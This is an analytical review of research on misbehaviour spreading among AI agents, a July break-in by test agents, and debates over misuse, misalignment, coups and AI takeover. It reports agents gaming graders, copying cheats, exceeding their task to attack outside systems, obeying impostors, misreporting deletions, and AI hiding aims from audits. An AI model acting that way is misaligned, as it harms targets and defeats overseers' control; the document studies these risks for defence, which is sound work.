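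Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the file had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit also carried over to new tasks. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem where the file was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks would therefore remove most of the habit, unless the cheat stayed in a file that the new agents read.

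### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a larger group. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

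This is weaker evidence of spread than the experiments with planted files, because Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours. Of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, only six (about 3%) were neighbours of the planted cheater, but 11% cheated in the first round, so most of them must have had another reason. One possible reason is that they saw honest agents fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the file was empty.

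All 12 networks had a planted cheater, so nobody knows how much cheating would have risen without one. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although a planted agent was cheating there too. The effect of warnings is the firmest network result, because Vaid controlled who gave them. When the planted honest agents warned the others, 12% cheated after three rounds instead of 30%.

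### Cheats and harmful instructions that pass between models

A model that rarely copies others in one setting may do so often in another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to trick the program that marks their code. They then gave the results to other models as examples to use on different tasks. With ten examples of the more contagious trick, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Here an OpenAI model rarely copied the trick and an Anthropic model often did, the opposite of Vaid's result, although the two studies tested different versions. A trick's appearance also affected how often it was copied. Claude Opus 4.7 used a second trick, which looked less like ordinary testing code,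 in only 19% of its submissions.

Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent learned from the code of the one before. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally crowded out the cheats. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheats often persisted after the agent that introduced them had left. In one model's chains, the cheats became more common as agents attached more persuasive justifications to them. The results on hard tasks fit the July attack, where agents discussed almost only the tasks they could not solve.

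Beliefs and instructions can spread in a similar way. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a belief and an urge to pass it on, then tested whether the belief reached the other five agents in a coding team or survived along a chain of agents that met in pairs. In one team, agents picked up a love of whales and began planning software to translate whale calls.

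Harmful beliefs spread less readily than harmless ones. The belief that AI should dominate people took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even where it took hold, agents rarely took seriously harmful actions. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They developed the messages to spread, so their results show that such beliefs can spread, but not how often they do so unprompted.

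The messages often changed as agents passed them along. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into one expressing concern for the stability of the computer systems the agents ran on. Later agents kept spreading the message even though the original aim had disappeared. Someone who starts a cascade can therefore lose control of its content, which matters more to a person with a particular goal than to one who only wants disruption.

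### Six agents and twenty researchers

Laboratory tasks leave out most of what agents meet in ordinary use, such as strangers, email and conflicting requests. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six agents that had long-term memory, email accounts and control of their own computers, and could talk to people and one another on the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail over two weeks in February 2026.

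The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. When a researcher took the owner's display name and opened a new private chat, an agent mistook the researcher for the owner and deleted its own memory files. An agent also disabled its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email containing it was still on the server.

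Agents passed both useful skills and harmful rules to each other. One taught another to download research papers. Another had adopted rules that a researcher could secretly change, and it shared them with a second agent unprompted. Following the rules, it also tried to persuade other agents to shut down. In a later test, a researcher posing as the agent's owner described an invented emergency, and the agent emailed a false accusation to its entire mailing list.

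Caution also spread between agents. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the second promised to refuse them in future, though Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of that promise in its memory. An agent also refused every attempt to make it broadcast an openly malicious message to other agents.

None of these chains went far. In one test, a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other, and they stopped on their own after about an hour. The researchers ran this test because of an earlier false alarm, in which an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless exchange with another. A person had in fact been prompting the two agents every few messages.

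Case studies like these prove that a failure can happen, but they do not measure how often it does. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate rates and did not document every attempt that failed. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The researchers also ignored the agent software's security advice not to let strangers talk to an agent directly.

### How much of Moltbook people steered

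Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had a much larger population. Agents there seemed to found a religion, claim consciousness and call for the end of humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, studied two weeks of activity by 55,932 agents to find out how much of it came from people.

The method relies on timing. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person who tells it to post immediately makes the gaps between posts less even. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts,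 15.3% seemed autonomous, 54.8% seemed to be under human influence and 29.9% were unclear.

These shares are rough, because a technical fault can also make posting irregular. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours afterward, 88% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, as expected if attentive owners were steering them. But Li attributes a later rise in regular posting to agents that needed no reconnection, which contradicts the reasoning behind the check.

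Other evidence points to heavy human involvement. Security researchers at Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Four accounts, probably controlled by one person, wrote about a third of the comments, nearly all of them on a single day. None of the six themes that attracted the most attention began with a clearly autonomous agent. After the shutdown, anti-human manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%.

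*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human participants. That assumption is unsafe because the site reportedly did little or nothing to check whether agents or people ran the accounts (*Let There Be Claws*, 2026).

Moltbook also provides less evidence of a cascade than the headlines suggested. About 91% of the material on the six themes appeared in new posts rather than replies, which looks more like broadcasting than conversation. This count would miss cases where an agent read one post and copied its theme in another. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be largely a superficial imitation of human online behaviour, without sustained exchange.

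### Observed and hypothetical cascades

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can conflict, and agents that should compete can collude. It also lists seven risk factors, several of which describe ways a cascade can grow, such as errors that spread through a network, feedback loops and chains of security failures. Schroeder de Witt adds that harm can emerge from agents' interactions without an outside attacker. In 2025 the examples of this came from games and simulations, but the July attack has since provided a live one.

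| Type of cascade | Evidence among AI agents |
|---|---|
| A cheat or error spreads from agent to agent | Controlled experiments, and probably the July attack |
| Harm emerges without an outside attacker | The July attack |
| An attacker reaches further agents through the first | Experiments with small teams and chains, and single steps in *Agents of Chaos* |
| Agents react to one another in a growing loop | Only a conversation that researchers arranged and that ended by itself |
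| A failure spreads among agents of many companies | Hypothetical |

Feedback loops among simpler trading programs have caused serious harm, so the lack of a large example among AI agents may only mean that few companies have yet connected such agents to one another. The same may be true of failures that spread across companies. Researchers could simulate these failures, but the results would depend on their guesses about how companies will connect their agents.

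### From the laboratory to real work

The experiments could exaggerate the danger in two ways. In Vaid's experiments on spread, no honest agent could pass the tests, while most real tasks have honest solutions that can crowd out cheats. Cheating on a programming test is also much less serious than attacking a company, and an agent that copies a cheat might refuse to take part in an attack. But impossible tasks also arise by accident, as OpenAI found with its hacking test, and many of its agents did go from cheating to attacking.

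Using identical models probably also made the spread look stronger. Vaid's first 14 experiments, including all the networks, used only GPT-5.6 Luna. In a network with many Claude Opus 5.5 agents, some agents would not have passed the cheat on. But mixing models does not guarantee weaker spread, since small open models passed cheats to much stronger ones in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

The networks' small size could have had the opposite effect. Each of Vaid's agents saw only six neighbours for a few rounds, whereas the agents in July all shared one message board and could use it for days. Redwood Research suggests that training agents to work in teams may teach them to comply with other agents' requests and copy their behaviour, even when those agents are misaligned. If so, cascades could become easier to start as companies train their agents to cooperate better.

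### Whether it mattered who started

None of these studies was designed to compare cascades started by humans and by AIs, but some of their results are relevant. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat that had arisen unprompted, compared with 96% on the same model after seeing one that Vaid had planted.

Agents copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). Vaid presented both kinds in the same ways, as a teammate's work or the agent's own, so the difference probably came from the code itself. An AI that starts a cascade may therefore be better than a person at writing something that other agents will copy, but a malicious person can get the same advantage by having an agent write it.

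On Moltbook, threads probably started by people received about 24 comments on average, compared with 15 for threads started by autonomous agents. The people may simply have chosen more provocative topics.

Human involvement may matter more for how long a cascade lasts. The anti-human posts on Moltbook mostly disappeared after owners had to reconnect their agents, which suggests people had been keeping the posts going. But in July, the agents kept one another going for days without human help.

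## One threat or two: the argument over defences

Defenders may gain little by asking who wrote a harmful message if agents respond to it in much the same way regardless of the author. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) went further and proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because it helps neither engineers nor governments.

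### The "very first bit"

Ngo argued that someone who uses AI as a tool still has to carry out the crime, but that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. The result looks in many ways like the work of a misaligned agent, "except for the very first bit", which is the human's instruction. Ngo doubted that this difference should decide how people classify threats. The campaigns of 2026 fit this description fairly well. One hacker, for example, typed a single short instruction and left the rest to the agents.

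Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more than whether it is human. He pointed out that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people often treat these weapons as a problem of terrorists misusing AI. The terrorist threat is a reason not to publish model weights. But a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes them, so open models might mainly help the defence against states. The advice on publishing weights can therefore reverse even though both attackers are malicious humans. Misaligned AI varies just as much in scale, and a model on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

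Ngo suggested a replacement concept, the "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He thinks defenders can mostly treat the problem the same way whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and even if nobody knows which. People who fear small coalitions worry about powerful AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about too few people controlling it. Ngo hoped that a shared concept would stop AI safety from splitting into two political camps.

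The concept of a misaligned coalition fits coups better than hacking. A ransomware gang wants money rather than power, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool the program that graded their test. Passwords and servers could count as power, but then nearly every criminal hacker would belong to a misaligned coalition.

Merging the categories could also make misalignment easier to overlook. Policymakers are starting to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank. If they had only one category, they might count a law against hackers as progress on both. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misuse and misalignment separately, but it also gives concentration of power its own heading, which partly reflects Ngo's point about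 size.

Some doubts about the categories of misuse and misalignment don't depend on agents. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines AI that gives a group of people what they want by using up future or distant resources that they neither own nor care about. The people don't set out to cause a disaster, and the AI does what they want, so neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" fits well.

### Testing the technical parallels

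Ngo claims that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the engineering work that prevents misalignment. His simplest example is monitoring. A company that hosts a model can record what users ask and what agents do, and can use many of the same tools to look for both criminals and misaligned agents.

The July attack suggests that misaligned agents may currently reveal their intentions more openly than criminals do. OpenAI found that its agents wrote openly about deceiving the program that marked them, and it saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. It has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A careful criminal keeps the real purpose out of the conversation, so a monitor that looks for stated bad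 intentions could catch the agents but miss the person. A monitor that looks for break-ins could catch both.

Alerts only help if someone acts on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and found them using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that this was one of several warning signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The staff might have reacted more strongly to a human intruder, since odd behaviour during a test probably seems less alarming than a break-in by a person.

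Ngo also compared deceptive alignment with backdoors. A deceptively aligned model behaves well until it sees a good opportunity to pursue other aims, while a model with a backdoor does so until it receives a trigger that someone planted in training. In both cases, engineers have to find the rare inputs that radically change the model's behaviour.

A person who plants a backdoor in a model can choose a trigger that nobody would guess. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, strings of eight letters, so testers have almost no chance of finding the trigger by trial and error. They have a better chance of catching a model that waits for an opportunity to cause harm, because they can stage realistic opportunities. Guarding the training data against tampering can prevent a backdoor, but not a harmful aim that ordinary training produces by accident. A method that detects harmful plans in a model's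 internal activity might work for both, and researchers could reasonably develop it without knowing which threat they will face.

Ngo's last technical pair is jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, and hidden messages between AIs. He sees both as inputs that lead an AI to do something bad, except that a human usually writes the jailbreak. In experiments on cheating, agents copied a planted cheat about as often as one that had arisen unprompted, which supports this comparison. OpenAI now plans to train agents to resist manipulation through channels they cannot verify, which should help against messages from criminals and from other agents.

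The comparison works only if the receiving agent would otherwise behave well. Two agents that already share a harmful aim can exchange hidden messages without either one manipulating the other. Making them harder to manipulate would not stop them, and could help them ignore a human who tries to intervene.

### A coup and an AI takeover, step by step

Ngo's remaining parallel is between a rogue AI and a few humans concentrating power in their own hands. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the human side in detail. It concerns future AI that outperforms top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company might use such systems to seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

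The forum post *AI-enabled coups*, which introduces the report, compares such coups with AI takeover in three steps. First, people develop superhuman AI. Then either the AI is misaligned and seeks power, or a small group controls it. Finally, the AI seizes power for itself or for the group. The two are most alike when a leader secretly makes the AI loyal to themselves.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
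|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds AI that surpasses top experts | The same |
| Source of the aim | Training produces an aim that nobody intended | A leader has the AI trained to be secretly loyal |
| Testing | The AI hides its aim and passes | The same |
| Next generation | The AI helps build its successors and passes the aim on | The same |
| Deployment | The armed forces adopt the new systems | The same |
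| Seizure | The systems take power for themselves | The systems take power for the leader |

The only independent difference between the two cases is whether the aim comes from the AI or from a human, which determines who benefits. A successful audit before deployment would prevent both outcomes, and so would keeping the systems out of the armed forces.

The change still affects who can carry out the audit. An internal audit could be adequate against misaligned AI, because a chief executive who fears misalignment has good reason to look for hidden aims. It could be useless if the chief executive who commissioned it also planted the loyalty, and so would want the audit to fail. Forethought recommends that security measures hold even against senior executives and that several independent groups test whether the models follow their published rules.

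The comparison is weaker for the other two routes to a coup. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with openly obedient AI, which would have no hidden aim to find. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI so capable that its advice and weapons designs are enough for a coup. That AI might do only what its users ask.

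For these cases, Forethought recommends sharing capabilities among several institutions and ensuring that nobody directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments should also buy military AI from several suppliers. That would help against an overly powerful general, but it would help less against a flaw that the suppliers' models share.

Some measures could reduce one danger and increase the other. Merging all advanced AI work into one national project might end a race in which companies neglect safety, but would also give the project's leader enormous power. Forethought advises against such centralisation unless other risks make it necessary.

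A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Its leader would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily ask people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plan. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader asked what to call a coup in which the AIs keep a human leader for a while because it suits them, but are almost certain to end up in control. The leader would believe the coup had succeeded. Ngo's concept handles this case well because it does not require deciding who was really in charge.

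### Whether a human takeover would be worse

Even if AI and human takeovers would happen in similar ways, one might have worse results. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, although he calls the piece a rough research note. He argues that evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, while companies train AI to be kind and honest and can monitor it far more closely than society monitors a child. People who seize power are also likely to be unusually ruthless, and may be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would, though a dictator who took such an AI's advice could avoid them too.

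But the AI that takes over would not be an average AI either. Suppose we score the values of humans and AIs, with higher scores being better, and only those who score below −2 would seize power. If human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the humans who would seize power average about −2.4. Suppose AI scores also follow a bell curve, with an average of 1 but a standard deviation of 3 because we know much less about how AIs will turn out. The AIs that would seize power then average about −3.6. In this example, they have worse values than the humans who would seize power, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

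Davidson illustrates this point with a graph and then qualifies it. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on what they want than on how much they respect laws and other people's freedom. An AI might have good aims but lack that restraint, so a takeover would not prove that its aims were terrible. He also worries that companies will train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success, and devote a smaller share of training to kindness.

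Readers raised this last worry in replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One reader thought Davidson was right if AI is easy to align but wrong if it is hard, and expected that training AI by rewarding results would make alignment harder. OpenAI later found that such training had rewarded agents for probing forbidden systems, which gives this reply some support.

Another reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead, while a misaligned AI's goals are unpredictable. Someone replied that dictators have so far needed other people, and that a dictator who could replace everyone with AI might kill nearly all of them. The reader answered that most human desires involve other humans, even the desire to make them cower, and that a living population can still hope for change.

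This disagreement could greatly affect how much effort each danger deserves, though it is not about which defences work. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover would destroy 10%. If a human takeover reliably prevented an AI takeover, it would reduce the expected loss whenever the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10%. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raised this as an objection to prioritising work against coups. The objection is much weaker if a coup makes an AI takeover easier, or if human rule would be as bad as Davidson fears.

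### How better alignment can help a criminal

A strong reason to keep two categories is that work on one danger can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this argument about AGI, by which they mean future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of thinking. They build on earlier work by Friederich, and by Yum on language agents and malevolent design. Friederich writes that a completely aligned system "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". If the operators want to dominate everyone else, the system will help them.

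An unreliable AI agent would be of little use to a criminal. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and fails if the agent gets any step wrong. An agent that does what its operator wants on 90% of steps has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of completing the plan. If better training raises the rate to 99%, the chance rises to about 61%. The calculation is the same whether the operator is a hospital or a criminal. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller, but this reasoning is roughly why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think catastrophic misuse would be very hard without alignment.

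In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to someone who wants dangerous information. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by adding patterns to its internal activity. Engineers can use it to make a model less or more likely to seek power.

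Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it, but changing its training requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Publishing the weights gives everyone the access needed for all three.

Corrigibility, a common goal in AI safety, creates the same problem more directly. A corrigible system accepts correction, including changes to its goals. This lets an engineer repair a misaligned system, but it also lets whoever takes control repurpose a well-behaved one.

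One objection is that training a model to refuse harmful requests is also a kind of alignment and makes misuse harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this helps but doubt that it is enough, since users keep finding ways around refusals and a small amount of further training can remove them. Without the training that makes a model helpful, there would also be less to refuse. They concede that their conclusions about AGI are speculative, but the campaigns of 2026 provide some support. More reliable agents would have served BOSSAI's operator better than the error-prone ones in that campaign.

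The two dangers may also last for different lengths of time. If researchers discovered how to build AI that reliably follows its operators, and every developer used the method, the danger from misaligned AI would shrink to almost nothing. But the danger from malicious operators would last as long as such AI existed, because new operators would keep replacing old ones.

### Alignment without the trade-off

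The trade-off depends on what engineers align the AI with. A system that serves one person can harm everyone else for that person's benefit. A system that gives weight to everyone whose interests count morally could not harm any of them without going against its own aims. An AI that refuses illegal orders is a more modest version of this idea. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that someone with enough access could retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

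Another approach is to limit the AI's goals. A goal such as "have fun tonight" is over by morning, but an AI trying to "maximize pleasure" without limits in time or space would always have a use for more power. Systems with limited goals, or with habits suited to particular situations instead of long plans, might have less reason to take over even if they are somewhat misaligned. They would also be less useful to a dictator, but so would they be to an honest company.

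Engineers could also give an AI goals that stay fixed when its operator's wishes change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this static alignment, as opposed to dynamic alignment, where the AI's goals change with the operator's. An operator who later turned malicious would find a statically aligned system harder to misuse. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and the system would become misaligned whenever they did.

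An AI could go further and actively resist misuse. A superhuman agent that did this might be very hard to turn against the public. The main objection is that it might be just as hard to correct. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people should at least be able to adjust an AI's values, since a mistake in those values could otherwise become permanent. But owners who can correct an AI can also misuse it, which is the same problem that corrigibility raises.

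Robustness research is meant to make a system behave consistently when given strange or hostile inputs. It could block jailbreaks without making the system more obedient, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that it would also preserve any bad goals the system already had. They also recommend AI control, which means limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned.

They are most optimistic about rules for the people and companies around the AI. Independent risk assessments, clearer liability and a slower race between developers would plausibly reduce both dangers, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. So the trade-off applies to particular techniques, and a government that funds only those techniques could unintentionally make misuse worse.

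### Comparing the defences

Each of the six defences in the table works in a different place, such as an AI company's sign-up page or a victim's server. The answers assume that a malicious person can lie and switch models, and that a malicious agent begins on its developer's computers.

| Defence | Against a person directing agents | Against agents that no person directs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking users' identities | Keeps out some criminals and helps trace others, but not those with stolen accounts or their own models | Does not help when the user is honest or is the developer |
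| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Stops or slows some attacks until the person finds a convincing lie or another model | Does not help directly, because nobody makes a harmful request |
| Monitoring agents | Works on a company's servers, but not on the criminal's own | Works if the developer watches the agents and acts on alerts |
| Hardening targets | Works | Works |
| Limiting access to model weights | Keeps the strongest models from many criminals | Makes it harder for agents to copy themselves elsewhere, but does not restrain them on the developer's servers |
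| Prosecution | Deters some people and stops others | May leave nobody to charge with the attack itself |

Hardening targets works equally well against a malicious AI agent and a malicious human directing many agents, because software updates and strong passwords protect a server whatever the attacker's motive. Prosecution and identity checks, however, depend heavily on a person having started the attack.

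Identity checks could help more against an escaped agent than the table suggests. If companies that rent out computers had to verify their customers' identities, an agent would need a human identity, or someone willing to lend one, to rent more computing power. It would face some of the same obstacles as a wanted criminal. Agents running on hijacked computers would avoid the check, as human hackers already do.

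Refusal training might also help indirectly. Developers who train an agent to recognise and refuse a break-in hope that it will also refuse when the suggestion comes from another agent or from its own planning. A few agents in July did refuse, but the other agents' behaviour shows that developers cannot rely on it.

Limits on weights come closest to Ngo's point about size. They may greatly hinder a gang that cannot train its own model but do almost nothing to stop a state that can. Many models' weights are also already public. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their creators labelled "guardrail-free", according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. The label does not show how capable those models are, and ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, but someone looking for a model that will not refuse has many to try.

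Such limits can hurt defenders too. When other models refused to help with its investigation, Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*. Without a capable open model, Hugging Face would have taken longer to understand the attack.

### Production safeguards and open models

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often agents working on ExploitGym break into systems outside their task. OpenAI compared agents given only the short, general instructions used in research with agents given the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. The Codex instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its original level.

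That is a reduction of more than 99% from the attack rate with the research instructions. If 200 out of 1,000 agents had attacked with those instructions, fewer than 2 would have done so with Codex's. Among 20,000 agents, that rate could still leave almost 40 attackers. One agent's post was enough to start the July message board, so even a few attackers may matter if agents can reach one another.

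The result also does not show which part of the setup made the difference. The July agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw in each program, and many ignored them. Clearer wording, the surrounding software, or both may have helped. OpenAI published neither the original rate nor the number of trials.

Still, the effect is large. If changing the agents' instructions and software can remove most of the attacks, their harmful aim was probably closer to a bad habit that the research setup permitted than to a settled purpose. An agent with a settled harmful aim might ignore such instructions, or follow them until it had a better opportunity to attack.

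A criminal who runs an open model can leave the safeguards out. The criminal writes the agent's instructions and is unlikely to tell it to stay within the law. Codex also has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions and blocks them or asks the user for confirmation. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July records the company tested. But a criminal would confirm a break-in if asked, and one running their own software could remove the confirmation step.

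The same setup can therefore work very well on agents with an honest operator and fail completely when the operator is the attacker. This meets the test for a difference in kind, at least for the developer. The first step determines whether the person in control wants the safeguards to work, even if Ngo is right that everything after it looks alike.

A criminal who uses a company's hosted product is in between. The company can block dangerous requests before they reach the model, and OpenAI reports that its filters for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. The criminal can rephrase the request but cannot remove the filter. The filter offers less protection the more the criminal can do with an open model instead.

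### A "critical shift" under the same rules

OpenAI called the autonomous hacking abilities seen in July "a critical shift in the security landscape". Shortly afterwards, it wrote that attacking agent collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Both statements can be true, because attackers can gain new abilities without defenders needing new ways to stop them.

Organisations can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Agents can pursue many routes at once and share what they find, so a small configuration mistake that a human intruder might have overlooked becomes much more dangerous. OpenAI expects criminals to copy the July method and improve on it.

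The old rules are to give each account only the access it needs, separate systems from one another and require strong proof of identity. OpenAI adds that the controls should be independent, so that beating one does not help an attacker beat the next. Suppose an attacker must get past three controls, and each attempt at a control has a 1% chance of success. If defenders notice every failure and send the attacker back to the beginning, getting through takes about a million attempts on average (100 × 100 × 100). If the attacker keeps every gain, it takes an average of only 300 (100 + 100 + 100).

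The agents in July were closer to the second case, because they posted working credentials and methods on a shared board where others could build on them. Adding a fourth control would raise the total only to 400 attempts, which a collective might make in minutes. Defenders gain much more from detecting an intrusion quickly, changing the stolen passwords and shutting the attacker out. Human gangs also share what they learn, so the same remedy works against them, though agents are so fast that using it against them may require automated defenders.

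For a company such as Hugging Face, then, the July attack called for familiar defences at a faster pace, which is a difference of degree. OpenAI had an interest in stressing how new the attack was, since novelty makes its failure to prevent it easier to excuse. But the second statement works against that interest, because saying that the old rules still apply invites people to ask whether OpenAI followed them. The warnings it missed in June suggest that ordinary caution could have helped a lot.

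OpenAI plans to prevent another attack through containment, monitoring, incident response and alignment. The first three resemble a bank's defences against human intruders, but a bank has no equivalent of alignment because it cannot retrain the people who might rob it.
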